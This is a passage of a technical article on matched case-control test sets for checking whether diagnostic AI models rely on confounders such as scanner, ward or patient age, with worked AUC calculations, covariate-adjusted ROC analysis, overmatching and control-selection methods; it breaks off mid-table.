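# Matched case-control test sets for detecting confounding in diagnostic AI models

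## Diagnostic models, confounders and matched test sets

A diagnostic AI model takes in a medical image or recording, such as a chest X-ray or a cough, and returns a score that is higher when disease is more likely. Developers judge the model by how well its scores separate cases (people, images or recordings with the disease) from controls (those without it). The model may separate them by detecting a clinical sign, such as the fracture line in a bone. It may also use something that merely accompanies the disease in the data, such as the patient's age or the machine that took the picture. A matched case-control test set helps researchers distinguish these two explanations. They choose cases and controls so that both groups have the same mix of ages, machines and other accompanying factors, then check whether the model can still separate them.

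### How developers train and test a model

Training a diagnostic model requires many labelled examples, and for X-rays the label often comes from the radiologist's written report. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. For one of them, Mount Sinai in New York, they labelled 405 reports by hand, trained a text-reading program on those, and used it to label the rest.

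The model was a convolutional neural network with nearly seven million adjustable numbers. It passes the pixel values through many layers of these numbers and outputs a probability for each diagnosis. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the predictions agree with the labels, but it doesn't specify which pixels should count. Any pattern that helps predict the label reduces the error, whether or not a doctor would accept it as evidence.

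Developers hold some data back to check whether the network has learned something general or only memorised its examples. Where Zech and colleagues had patient identifiers, they put 70% of patients in a training group, 10% in a tuning group, used for choices such as when to stop training, and 20% in a test group, kept from the network until the end.

This guards well against memorising, but it doesn't detect quirks of the source, because all three groups share them. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, gives an extreme example. Suppose that a disease is equally common in men and women, but most recruits with the disease are men and most healthy recruits are women, and that the model's inputs carry plenty of information about sex and none about the disease. The model learns to tell men from women, so it looks like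 an excellent diagnostic test on held-out recruits from the same sample but would fail in the general population. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that chest X-ray models are often tested only on data from the same source, so poor performance elsewhere goes unnoticed.

### The AUC

The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. That curve plots the share of cases a test catches against the share of controls it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a positive result moves from strict to lenient. The area has a simpler meaning, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought to radiologists: it is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. In symbols, with S for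 the score,

AUC = P(S_case > S_control) + ½ P(S_case = S_control).

To compute it, compare every case with every control. A pair earns 1 if the case scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if the control scores higher, and the AUC is the average. Take three cases with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three controls with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2:

| | Control at 0.6 | Control at 0.4 | Control at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
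| Case at 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case at 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case at 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The nine pairs total 7.5 points, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hanley and McNeil apply the same calculation to 109 CT scans, which one reader rated from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans make 2,958 pairs, which score 2,642 points, for an AUC of 0.893.

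The AUC depends only on the order of the scores and on which cases and controls are compared. If researchers randomly discard 90% of the controls, the AUC stays the same, apart from chance variation, because the remaining controls are still typical. If they discard controls by age or scanner, the remaining ones may be easier or harder to tell from the cases, so the AUC can change even though the model is the same.

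### What counts as a confounder

The term "confounder" comes from epidemiology, where researchers ask whether an exposure causes an outcome. Most epidemiologists use it to mean a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) gives the textbook example of age, smoking and lung cancer. Age raises the risk of lung cancer, and in the example smoking is more common among older people, so some of the extra cancer among smokers may be due to their age.

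A confounder is traditionally defined as a variable that precedes the exposure and is associated with both the exposure and the outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition is inadequate because adjusting for some such variables creates bias where there was none. After comparing six candidate definitions, they settle on a causal one, in which a confounder belongs to some set of pre-exposure variables that is sufficient to remove the bias but would no longer be sufficient if any member were dropped.

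Diagnostic AI uses the term "confounder" more loosely because its aim is to predict a disease from an image, not to estimate the effect of an exposure. The concern is that the model may rely on the wrong part of the image. Chaibub Neto defines a confounder as a variable that causes spurious associations between the model's inputs and the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, require only that it be associated with both the explanatory variable and the outcome. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, apply the term to any feature that a person would clearly rule out, such as a difference between X-ray machines.

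For matched test sets, a confounder is a variable that is associated with the disease in the data and readable from the model's input, but is not the clinical sign the model is supposed to detect. It need not cause anything. A scanner does not cause pneumonia, for example, but it can be a confounder if pneumonia patients were more likely than other patients to be scanned on it. Confounders that arise from how the data were collected, such as scanner, hospital, ward and microphone, are called acquisition variables.

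Some confounders also meet the epidemiologist's definition. Chaibub Neto describes a phone app meant to detect Parkinson's disease from a person's gait. Men get Parkinson's more often than women, and they are on average taller and take longer steps, so sex influences both the disease and the signal. Age does too, since older people move more slowly and are at higher risk. Recruitment adds to the biological link between age and disease among participants. Younger people are more comfortable with technology and more likely to enrol, while patients enrol because the disease concerns them.

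Whether a variable is a nuisance also depends on how the model is used, as Badgeley and colleagues point out. A model that works alone, say in screening, can only benefit from reading a patient's age off the image, because age does affect the risk. But a radiologist who already knows the patient's age may count it twice. Suppose that age triples the odds of a fracture. The radiologist triples the odds to allow for age, then takes the model's high score as new evidence from the bone and triples them again. If the score was high only because the patient looked old on the X-ray, the odds should have risen threefold, not ninefold.

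Statisticians who study diagnostic markers make a related distinction. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes three ways to handle a variable such as age: adjust for it, let the marker's accuracy vary with it, or combine it with the marker to improve prediction. Kerr and Pepe (2011) also distinguish adjusting for a variable from modelling it jointly with a new marker. Using a matched test set is a form of adjustment. It is suitable for measuring what the image adds for someone who already knows the matched variables, but poorly suited to evaluating a stand-alone risk score.

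### From the ward to the image

A medical image can reveal a patient's age because aging changes the body. It can also reflect how a hospital is organized, though it is less obvious how. Zech and colleagues found an example at Mount Sinai, where most chest X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The emergency department also took portable X-rays, but a smaller share of its patients had pneumonia (32.8%, compared with 41.1% on the inpatient wards).

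The two departments also used different machines, Konica Minolta on the wards and Fujifilm in the emergency department. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images in inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive lettering to mark the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. The researchers trained a network to tell the two departments' images apart, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. They noticed the difference only afterwards, when they went through the images by hand.

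So the patient's condition helps determine the ward, the ward determines which machine is used, and the machine determines how the pixels look. A model can therefore infer the machine from the pixels, then the ward, and then the chance of pneumonia, without using the lungs at all. The mark can be subtler than inverted colours. Networks have also identified the hospital from a chest X-ray and the scanner model from a hip X-ray.

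Zech and colleagues showed that their pneumonia model could have used the hospital department as a cue, but not that it did. On their figures, it would have gained little by doing so. Wards supplied 28,841 of the 31,076 portable images whose department was known. A model that only ranked every ward image above every emergency image would reach an AUC of only about 0.51, because most pairs of a case and a control would come from the same department and tie. With equal numbers of images from each department, the AUC would be about 0.54. Even a cue that is perfectly detectable can therefore add very little. Its value grows with the gap in disease rates between departments and with how evenly the images are split between them.

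### Case-control sampling and matching

The remedy also comes from epidemiology. In a case-control study, investigators compare the exposures of people with a disease and people without it (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*). They may include every available case, but they usually include only a small fraction of the people without the disease. These controls have to represent the population from which the cases arose, because investigators use them to estimate how common the exposure ordinarily is.

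Matching restricts who may serve as a control. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, defines it broadly as any method that aims to balance the distribution of background variables between two groups. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2* compares its two common forms. Individual matching pairs each subject with a comparator who shares the chosen characteristics, so a 70-year-old woman with a fracture is paired with a 70-year-old woman without one. Frequency matching makes only the overall proportions agree, so if 60% of the cases are women, 60% of the controls are too.

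Matching does not remove confounding from a case-control study, and Pearce (2015), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, lists the belief that it does among the common misconceptions about the design. Matching can even introduce confounding that the population did not have. *Thrombosis after Travel* describes a study of blood clots that used the patients' partners as controls. Partners tend to travel together, so the controls had travelled more than people in general. An uncorrected comparison would have understated the effect of travel, and the investigators had to account for this in the analysis. *Causal Diagrams* explains that the benefit of matching cases to controls is statistical efficiency. Matching does prevent confounding by the matched variables in cohort studies, where investigators match exposed people to unexposed people.

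To test whether a diagnostic model can separate cases from controls without relying on differences in scanner or patient age, researchers pick controls who resemble the cases in those respects. This deliberately makes the mix of patients unlike that of a real clinic, so the AUC on a matched test set doesn't predict how the model will perform on the patients a clinic ordinarily sees.

### The logic of the check

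Badgeley and colleagues trained a model once and did not change it afterwards. They kept the cases from the test data and drew several sets of controls, one at random and others matched to the cases on progressively longer lists of variables. Then they compared the model's AUCs on the resulting test sets. Since the model and the cases stay the same, any difference between the AUCs must come from the controls or from chance, as the samples are finite.

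A model that responds only to which machine took an image can still have a respectable AUC on a random test set. Suppose machine A took 80% of the cases' images and 20% of the controls', machine B took the rest, and the model gives every image from machine A a high score and every image from machine B a low one. On a random test set, the case scores higher in 64% of case-control pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and ties in another 32%, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If the controls are instead chosen so that 80% of them also come from machine A, the case scores higher in only 16% of pairs and ties in 68%, and the AUC is 0.16 + 0.34 = 0.50. Kooi makes the same point with accuracy, noting that a model that had classified its training data perfectly by manufacturer is right half the time when the manufacturers are split evenly within each class. A model that responded only to the disease, and whose scores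 did not shift with the machine, would have the same AUC on both test sets.

In the older literature, Stuart insists that investigators choose matches without using the outcomes, so that nobody can steer the sample towards a result they want. The same rule applies directly here, where the outcome is the model's score, so whoever selects the controls should not look at it.

Most real models presumably use both the clinical sign and the confounders, so their AUC may fall only part of the way. A partial fall is harder to interpret than the example suggests. In *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, Janes and Pepe (2008) found that accuracy measured on matched data can be biased unless the analysis also adjusts for the matching variables.

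## What matching does to a measured AUC

Janes and Pepe's warning about matched data follows from how the AUC counts pairs. Matching gives the case and control groups similar distributions of the matched variable, but the AUC compares every case with every control, so the two people in many pairs still differ on that variable. If the model's scores depend on the variable, it affects which person in those pairs scores higher.

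### Pairs within and between strata

Write y for disease, with y = 1 for a case and y = 0 for a control, and z for the confounder. Matching selects controls so that

P(z | y = 1) = P(z | y = 0)

for every value of z. In the test set, y and z are then independent: someone who knows only which scanner took an image can do no better than guess whether the patient has the disease. When researchers match on several variables, z stands for the whole combination, and balancing each variable separately is not enough. Suppose that half the cases are old men and half are young women, while half the controls are old women and half are young men. Both groups are half old and half male, yet a model that reads age and sex can separate them perfectly.

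People who share the same values of all the matching variables form a stratum. Let p₁(a) be the share of cases in stratum a and p₀(b) the share of controls in stratum b. Let A(a, b) be the chance that a random case from stratum a outscores a random control from stratum b, with a tie counting as half. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show that the ordinary AUC is a weighted average of these chances:

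AUC = Σₐ Σ_b p₁(a) p₀(b) A(a, b).

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the four terms for the case of two groups. When a and b are the same, A(a, b) is a within-stratum AUC, which compares cases only with controls from their own stratum. The other terms compare cases with controls from the other stratum. If researchers pick controls at random within each stratum, matching changes only the weights and leaves every A(a, b) the same.

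The earlier two-scanner example shows how much matching changes the weights. Scanner A took 80% of the cases' images and scanner B took 20%. Scanner A took 20% of the controls' images in the random test set and 80% in the matched one.

| Case's scanner | Control's scanner | Share of pairs, random test set | Share of pairs, matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| A | B | 0.64 | 0.16 |
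| B | A | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| B | B | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Matching raises the share of same-scanner pairs from 32% to 68% and balances the remaining mixed pairs. In the random test set, pairs with the case on A and the control on B outnumber the reverse by sixteen to one, so scoring scanner A images higher favors the case in nearly all of the mixed pairs. In the matched test set, the two kinds of mixed pair are equally common, so scoring A higher favors the control as often as the case.

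### Three models on two scanners

The first of three hypothetical models detects only which scanner produced an image, and it scores every image from scanner A above every image from scanner B. The second detects only the disease, with an AUC of 0.80 on each scanner and scores that do not shift between scanners. The third detects the disease as well as the second does on each scanner, but it also scores every scanner A image above every scanner B image.

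| What the model reads | Same scanner | Case on A, control on B | Case on B, control on A | AUC, random test set | AUC, matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Disease only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disease and scanner | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.896 | 0.704 |

The model that uses both disease and scanner signals has an AUC of 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.896 on the random test set and 0.68 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 0 = 0.704 on the matched test set. The matched AUC is lower than 0.80, the model's AUC within either scanner. Someone who saw only the matched AUC would rate this model below the disease-only model, although the two detect the disease equally well.

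The fall from 0.896 to 0.704 therefore has two parts. The drop from 0.896 to 0.80 is the advantage that the scanner gave the model in the random test set. The further drop to 0.704 arises because the scanner now acts as noise in the mixed pairs. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes the general effect, in which inconsistent rankings between groups can lower the overall AUC even when the model ranks people well inside each group. The noise is a defect if a hospital means to apply one threshold to images from both scanners, but the drop it causes does not measure how well the model detects disease.

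Few real models would sort images so completely by scanner. Suppose instead that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, that disease raises the average score by enough to give an AUC of 0.80 on each scanner, and that scanner A raises it by the same amount. A case on A then outscores a control on B about 95% of the time, and a case on B outscores a control on A half the time. The AUC is 0.886 in the random test set and 0.777 in the matched one. The pattern is the same as before but milder, with the matched AUC slightly below the within-stratum AUC.

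Researchers can also look at the cross-stratum terms directly. Kallus and Zhou proposed them as a check on fairness and applied them to COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending. Their model had similar AUCs among Black and white defendants, 0.737 and 0.701. But it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as lower risk than a white defendant who reoffended violently in only 60% of pairs, while it ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as lower risk than a Black defendant who reoffended violently in 81%. Comparing the AUCs within each group would have missed this difference. In the scanner example, both cross-stratum terms are 0.80 for the disease-only model, but they are 1 and 0 for the model that also uses the scanner.

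Matching can also raise an AUC. If the last model had learned to rank B images above A images, perhaps because its training hospital used the scanners the other way round, its AUC would be 0.296 in the random test set and 0.704 in the matched one. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, give simulated examples in which the unadjusted curve is too high and others in which it is too low. When the confounder raises scores, the curve is too high if the confounder is more common among cases and too low if it is more common among controls. They also prove that when the confounder is balanced, as in a matched test set, the unadjusted curve lies below the adjusted one if the curve within each stratum is concave (roughly, if a higher score always means higher odds of disease).

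### Adjusting for the matching variables

This is why Janes and Pepe (2008) called adjustment essential in matched studies. They recommended comparing cases with controls that have the same values of the matching variables, in the analysis as well as in the sampling. In *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy*, Janes and Pepe (2009) described the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which makes this comparison.

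An ordinary ROC curve applies the same threshold to everybody. The covariate-adjusted curve uses a separate threshold in each stratum. For a chosen false-positive rate t, find the threshold c_z(t) that a share t of the controls in stratum z exceed. Then count the cases who exceed the threshold for their own stratum:

AROC(t) = P(S_case > c_z(t)) = Σ_z p₁(z) ROC_z(t),

where ROC_z is the ordinary curve within stratum z. The curve is thus an average of the stratum curves, weighted by where the cases are. The area under it is the same average of the within-stratum AUCs, and it has a simple reading: the chance that a random case outscores a random control from the same stratum.

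The area is the average, over all cases, of the share of controls in the same stratum with lower scores, counting ties as half. For the model that reads both disease and scanner, the area is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.80. With a continuous variable such as age, there may be too few controls of exactly the same age as a case. Janes and colleagues then regress the controls' scores on age to estimate where each case would rank among controls of the same age. *Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve in studies that match controls* offers a simpler calculation for matched studies, with similar bias and precision. The software *ROCnReg* (2020) estimates both the unadjusted and the adjusted curve, and *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (2024) gives a formal test of whether they coincide.

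The adjusted area is 0.80 in the random test set too, because it uses only same-scanner pairs and does not depend on how many there are. Researchers could therefore estimate it without matching, but matching makes the estimate more precise. In the random test set, scanner A has 80% of the cases but only 20% of the controls, so most cases are compared with a small share of the controls. Janes and Pepe (2006), in the working paper that preceded the 2009 article, derive the variance of a point on the adjusted curve. When the confounder shifts the scores of cases and controls equally, the part of the variance that comes from the controls is proportional to Σ p₁(z)²/p₀(z). That sum is 0.64/0.2 + 0.04/0.8 = 3.25 in the random test set and 1 in the matched one, so the random test set would need more than three times as many controls to make this part of the variance as small.

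*A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk* (Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues, 2014) shows how much the adjustment can matter in real data. It examined breast density, the proportion of a mammogram that looks white, in 72 women who developed breast cancer and 486 women of similar ages who did not. Density is a strong risk factor for breast cancer, but it declines with age while the risk of cancer rises. The unadjusted AUC was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.61), and the interval includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. Comparing women only within age groups raised the AUC to 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67).

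Their other example is a lung cancer risk score built from smoking history and four other factors. The study matched each of 579 cases to two controls of the same age and sex. The score's unadjusted AUC was about 0.7, but its AUC within matched groups was 0.80, partly because the score was strongly correlated with age (coefficient 0.59). A diagnostic model whose scores correlate with age could lose as much AUC on an age-matched test set, and an unadjusted analysis would make it look worse than it is.

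Janes and colleagues object that the adjusted area is not a clinically relevant summary, because no doctor has to work out which of two people is the case. They prefer the share of cases a test catches at a fixed false-positive rate. The working paper reports this share for PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, in 429 men who developed the disease and 1,287 controls matched to them within a year of age. With thresholds set so that 5% of controls at each age tested positive, PSA caught 27% of the cases. The objection matters less when the aim is to find out what information a model uses, since the adjusted area is then a basis for comparison, not a forecast of clinical benefit.

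### When the matched controls are harder

Adjusting for a confounder removes the noise it adds to comparisons between cases and controls with different confounder values. Any remaining drop in AUC is not necessarily due to the model using the confounder, because matching can also select controls who are harder to distinguish from the cases.

Consider a model that detects cloudy patches in the lungs, a genuine sign of pneumonia, and does not respond to age in any other way. Old scars can look like such patches, and older people have more of them. Suppose that the model's AUC is 0.70 when the controls are old and 0.95 when they are young, whatever the age of the cases. If 80% of the cases are old but only 20% of the controls in the random test set are, its AUC there is

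0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.90.

In an age-matched test set, where 80% of the controls are old, it is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75.

The AUC has fallen by 0.15, although the model never used age to make its predictions. The covariate-adjusted AUC is also 0.75, since it compares old cases with old controls and young cases with young ones. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* explains the underlying principle for prognostic markers, which can separate patients better in one study than in another because the marker's distribution differs, and not only because its link with the outcome does.

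Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from the matched AUC alone. The most direct additional evidence would come from checking which old controls have scars. Suppose a radiologist finds scars in half of them, and a case outscores a scarred old control 45% of the time and an unscarred one 95% of the time. These rates average to an AUC of 0.70. The unscarred old controls are as easy to tell from cases as the young controls are, so the scars explain all of the added difficulty. If the model were using age, unscarred old controls would still score higher than young controls.

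Researchers can also compare the scores of old and young cases. A model that adds points for age adds them to old cases as well as old controls, whereas the model in the example gives old and young cases similar scores. This evidence is weaker because older patients may have more severe pneumonia, which would justify higher scores. Researchers might also ask radiologists to read both test sets. If the radiologists' accuracy falls by as much as the model's, the matched controls are probably just harder to classify, though radiologists can also guess a patient's age from an X-ray.

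An experiment can sometimes test the effect of an acquisition variable, such as the scanner. If the same patient is imaged on each scanner within a short time and the model's score changes substantially, the patient's disease cannot explain the change. Evidence about age will usually remain indirect, because nobody can image the same lungs at 40 and at 80 with everything else unchanged.

### Overmatching and residual confounding

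Whether to match on a variable depends on why it is associated with the disease. A causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, makes the possible reasons easier to distinguish.

Start with a dataset whose cases came mostly from a hospital with scanner A and whose controls came mostly from one with scanner B. Pneumonia causes cloudy patches, which appear in the image:

pneumonia → patches → image ← scanner.

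The scanner affects the image but is not an effect of pneumonia. It is associated with the disease only because of where the researchers found their cases and controls. Matching on scanner removes that association without changing how pneumonia affects the image.

Now take a model meant to detect heart failure, which often enlarges the heart:

heart failure → enlarged heart → image.

If researchers match on heart size, they select controls whose hearts are as large as the cases'. A model that read only heart size would then fall to an AUC of 0.5, just like the model that read only the scanner, even though heart size is a legitimate sign of the disease. Matching on something the disease itself causes is called overmatching, and it removes genuine signal. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from the AUCs alone. They have to know the direction of causation, either from medicine or from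 how the hospital works.

*The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* warns that matching makes controls resemble cases on everything correlated with the matching variable, which can make a valid marker look worse than it is. Researchers also do not always know whether a variable is a confounder or a step on the way to the disease. *Screening for Preterm Birth*, a search for blood markers, had one set of controls matched on age and another matched on age and body mass index, but used only the first set to search for markers, partly because of this uncertainty about body mass. The same doubt arises with symptoms, which a disease may cause but which also influence who gets tested.

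Acquisition variables can raise the problem as well. At Mount Sinai, where each ward or department had its own machines, severity reaches the image by two routes:

pneumonia → severity → ward → scanner → image

pneumonia → severity → patches → image.

Matching on ward stops the model from using the scanner to predict pneumonia, as intended. But it also selects controls who were ill enough to be admitted, and some of them will have fluid or collapsed tissue in their lungs that resembles pneumonia. The AUC might then fall for both reasons.

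Residual confounding is the opposite failure, in which a confounder continues to help the model after matching. It may be one that nobody recorded, or one that the records describe badly. It may also be one that the researchers grouped too coarsely. If they match on whether people are over 65, the cases over 65 may still be older than the controls over 65, and a model can still profit from reading age:

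age → disease

age → image.

Differences that the matched variable doesn't record can inflate even the within-stratum AUC. Suppose the archive labels two different machines "scanner A", and the newer one produced 70% of the cases' images under that label but only 30% of the controls'. A model that scored images only by machine, with higher scores for the newer one, would rank the case above the control in 49% of pairs and tie in 42%. Its within-stratum AUC would be 0.70, though it detected no disease. A good result on a matched test set therefore rules out only reliance on the matched variables, as researchers recorded and grouped them.

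Researchers also can't match on everything. *MS-Based Proteomics of Body Fluids*, a review of the search for disease markers in blood and other fluids, lists age, sex, genetic background, lifestyle, treatment and environment among the possible matching variables. It notes that researchers lack the information and samples to match on all of them, so they have to choose the ones they consider most relevant. Each added variable also shrinks the pool of eligible controls and raises the risk of overmatching.

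### From the matched test set to the clinic

A clinic does not choose its healthy patients to resemble its sick ones. In the pair decomposition, the matched test set replaces the clinic's p₀(b) with the cases' distribution. In their working paper, Janes and Pepe call age-matched controls "an artificially constructed control group" and consider the unadjusted curve from such data to be of no practical interest.

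If researchers know the clinic's distribution, they can undo the replacement. In the scanner example, controls on A make up 80% of the matched test set but 20% of the clinic's controls, so each gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or ¼. Each control on B gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. The weighted AUC of the model that reads both disease and scanner is 0.896 again. The correction assumes that the controls are typical of their strata, and it can be imprecise because a fifth of the controls now carries four-fifths of the weight.

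Matching also distorts estimates of how much a new test adds to information that doctors already have. Pepe, Fan and colleagues studied this in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (2012), using simulations and data on critically ill patients. Matched designs made a biomarker on its own look worse than it was, but exaggerated the improvement from adding it to known risk factors by a factor of 2 to 10. In some of their examples, matching made the worse of two biomarkers appear better.

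Matching exaggerates how much a biomarker adds because it removes the predictive value of the factors the biomarker has to improve on. Suppose that age alone gives an AUC of 0.80 in the clinic and a marker alone gives 0.70, and that both are normally distributed and unrelated among cases and among controls. Together they reach about 0.84, so the marker adds 0.04. In a perfectly age-matched sample, age alone gives 0.50 and the two together give 0.70, so the marker seems to add 0.20, five times as much. The same problem affects comparisons between an imaging model and a confounder-only baseline, a simple model that predicts the disease from the confounders without the image. The baseline must score about 0.5 on a matched test set, so beating it there is little evidence that the image would add much in practice.

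Pencina (2012), in *Caution Is Needed in the Interpretation of Added Value of Biomarkers*, argues that this helps explain why heart disease markers that look promising in matched studies disappoint when researchers later test them on whole cohorts. Pencina also describes two papers on similar markers that reached opposite conclusions about their added value, where one cohort had an age range of forty years and the other had a range of only four. Pencina advises matching on as few variables as possible, or applying the correction that Pepe and colleagues propose, which uses data on the matching factors from the wider population.

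That advice suits a study of how useful a marker will be, but a study of what a model relies on needs the matching. Some studies address both questions. *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case-control designs* (Bansal and Pepe, 2013) examines whether matching is worth the extra complication when the goal is to estimate a new marker's added value. In its simulations, matching made estimates of most measures of improvement more precise but could make some less so, and it helped less when there were more controls per case. Modelling how the new marker varies among the controls appeared to improve precision considerably. Discarding people to achieve a match can bias measured accuracy upwards, as experiments with planted confounders have shown.

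Measures that depend on the share of cases need particular care. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged by the model who have the disease. If π is the share of cases in the test set,

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

In a random test set where 10% of people are cases, a model that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of controls has a precision of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. In a matched test set with one control per case, its precision is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, even if matching leaves both error rates unchanged. With three controls per case, it is 73%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of cases caught, also depends on the share of cases in the test set. For a model that guesses at random, this area roughly equals that share, so it would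 rise from about 0.1 in the random test set to 0.5 in the matched set with one control per case.

The AUC does not depend on the share of cases, but precision does. Comparing precision on random and matched test sets therefore requires the same ratio of cases to controls in both. Otherwise, a confounded model could appear to improve on the matched set.

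## How a matched test set is built

Researchers build a matched test set from people whose data the developers held out of training. They choose the matching variables, select the controls and check that the cases and controls are alike, all before looking at the model's scores for those people.

### Choosing the variables

Researchers can match only on variables that the hospital recorded. A medical image file has a header that records the scanner, the date and many technical settings. The radiology department's notes record the patient's symptoms and how long the image waited for a reading. Badgeley and colleagues took 19 variables from these two sources for their hip X-rays. Five described the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 described the hospital's process, such as the department, the scanner model and whether the order was urgent. They left out hundreds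 of other header fields, most of which were small technical details, such as the height of the table, or were closely correlated with variables already on the list.

The next step is to test which of these variables are associated with the disease and which can be predicted from the input. Badgeley and colleagues tested for association with Fisher's exact test, which compares counts in a two-by-two table, such as fracture against scanner. They repeated the test within each scanner and found that four variables with no overall association with fracture were associated with it on at least one scanner. They also trained a separate model to predict each variable from the X-ray. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the image contains little information about the variable, though a stronger network might still detect some.

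Stuart advises researchers to include more matching variables rather than fewer, because leaving out an important confounder usually does more harm than including an irrelevant variable. The exception is any variable the disease may affect, such as the time an image waits for a reading, which may depend on how obvious the fracture is. Matching only on easily obtained demographics tends to work poorly. When the list has to be short, researchers can still check the balance of the variables they left out.

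### A ladder of test sets

A single matched test set can show that the AUC falls, but not which variables are responsible. Badgeley and colleagues drew a series of test sets that helps identify them. The controls were random in the first set, matched on age and sex in the second, on all five patient variables in the third, and on patient and hospital variables in the fourth. If the AUC falls only in the fourth set, the hospital variables are the first explanation to consider.

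Test sets with different levels of matching need the same cases and the same number of controls per case. Strict matching can leave some cases without a suitable control, and dropping those cases may change the AUC simply because they were unusually easy or hard to classify. One solution is to build the strictest test set first and use only its matched cases in all the others.

Matching on one variable can also balance another. When Badgeley and colleagues added symptoms to the matching variables, the odds of fracture became equal on the two main scanners, although they had not yet matched on scanner. They took this as a sign that the hospital sends patients to different scanners depending on their symptoms. A fall in AUC after matching on symptoms could therefore be due to the scanner. A second series of test sets that adds the acquisition variables before the symptoms would help separate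 the two effects. But if the AUC falls with whichever group is added first, the data cannot separate them.

### Exact balancing

The simplest way to select people is to balance every stratum exactly:

1. Assign each person to a stratum, such as women over 70 on scanner A.
2. Count the cases and the controls in each stratum.
3. Take the smaller of the two counts, and draw that many cases and that many controls at random.
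4. Pool the draws from all strata.

| Stratum | Cases | Controls | Drawn from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 70, scanner A | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Women over 70, scanner B | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Men over 70, scanner A | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled test set has 35 cases and 35 controls, with identical numbers in every stratum. But it leaves out 45 of the 80 cases, including all the men.

No selection method can make up for a stratum without controls. In the voice recordings that Purkayastha (2026) analysed in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, all 62 Canadians in the Parkinson's comparison had the disease. A model could classify all of them correctly by recognising that the recordings were Canadian, and there were no Canadian controls on which this would produce errors. Purkayastha therefore restricted some analyses to American participants.

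Exact balancing also becomes impractical when there are many variables. Six age bands, two sexes, five yes-or-no symptoms and four scanners make 1,536 strata, most of which will be empty or contain only cases or only controls. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that began with groups of 671 and 523 people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categorical variables. Wider age bands would keep more people in the matched set but leave residual confounding.

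Harvey, Moreau and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in multi-task learning for fMRI-based diagnosis*, used a compromise called the General Class Balancer to compare brain scans of people with and without rare genetic variants. It matches categories such as sex and scanning site exactly, and divides continuous variables such as age into finer and finer bins until the groups no longer differ significantly. It repeatedly failed to find a match for one person, so the researchers picked the closest control by hand.

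### Nearest controls by Gower's distance

Instead of requiring exact agreement, researchers can look for the most similar control. Badgeley and colleagues measured similarity with Gower's distance, which can combine numbers and categories. For K variables, the distance between case i and control j is

d(i, j) = (1/K) Σₖ dₖ(i, j).

For a numerical variable, dₖ is the difference between the two people divided by the variable's range in the data. For a category, it is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The selection is then "greedy":

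1. Calculate the distance between every case and every control.
2. Take one case and select its nearest control.
3. Remove that control from the pool and go on to the next case.

Suppose that ages in the data span 80 years and body mass index spans 30 points, and that a case has two possible controls:

| Variable | Case | Older control | dₖ | Younger control | dₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 78 | 72 | 0.075 | 38 | 0.5 |
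| Body mass index | 24 | 27 | 0.1 | 24 | 0 |
| Sex | Woman | Woman | 0 | Woman | 0 |
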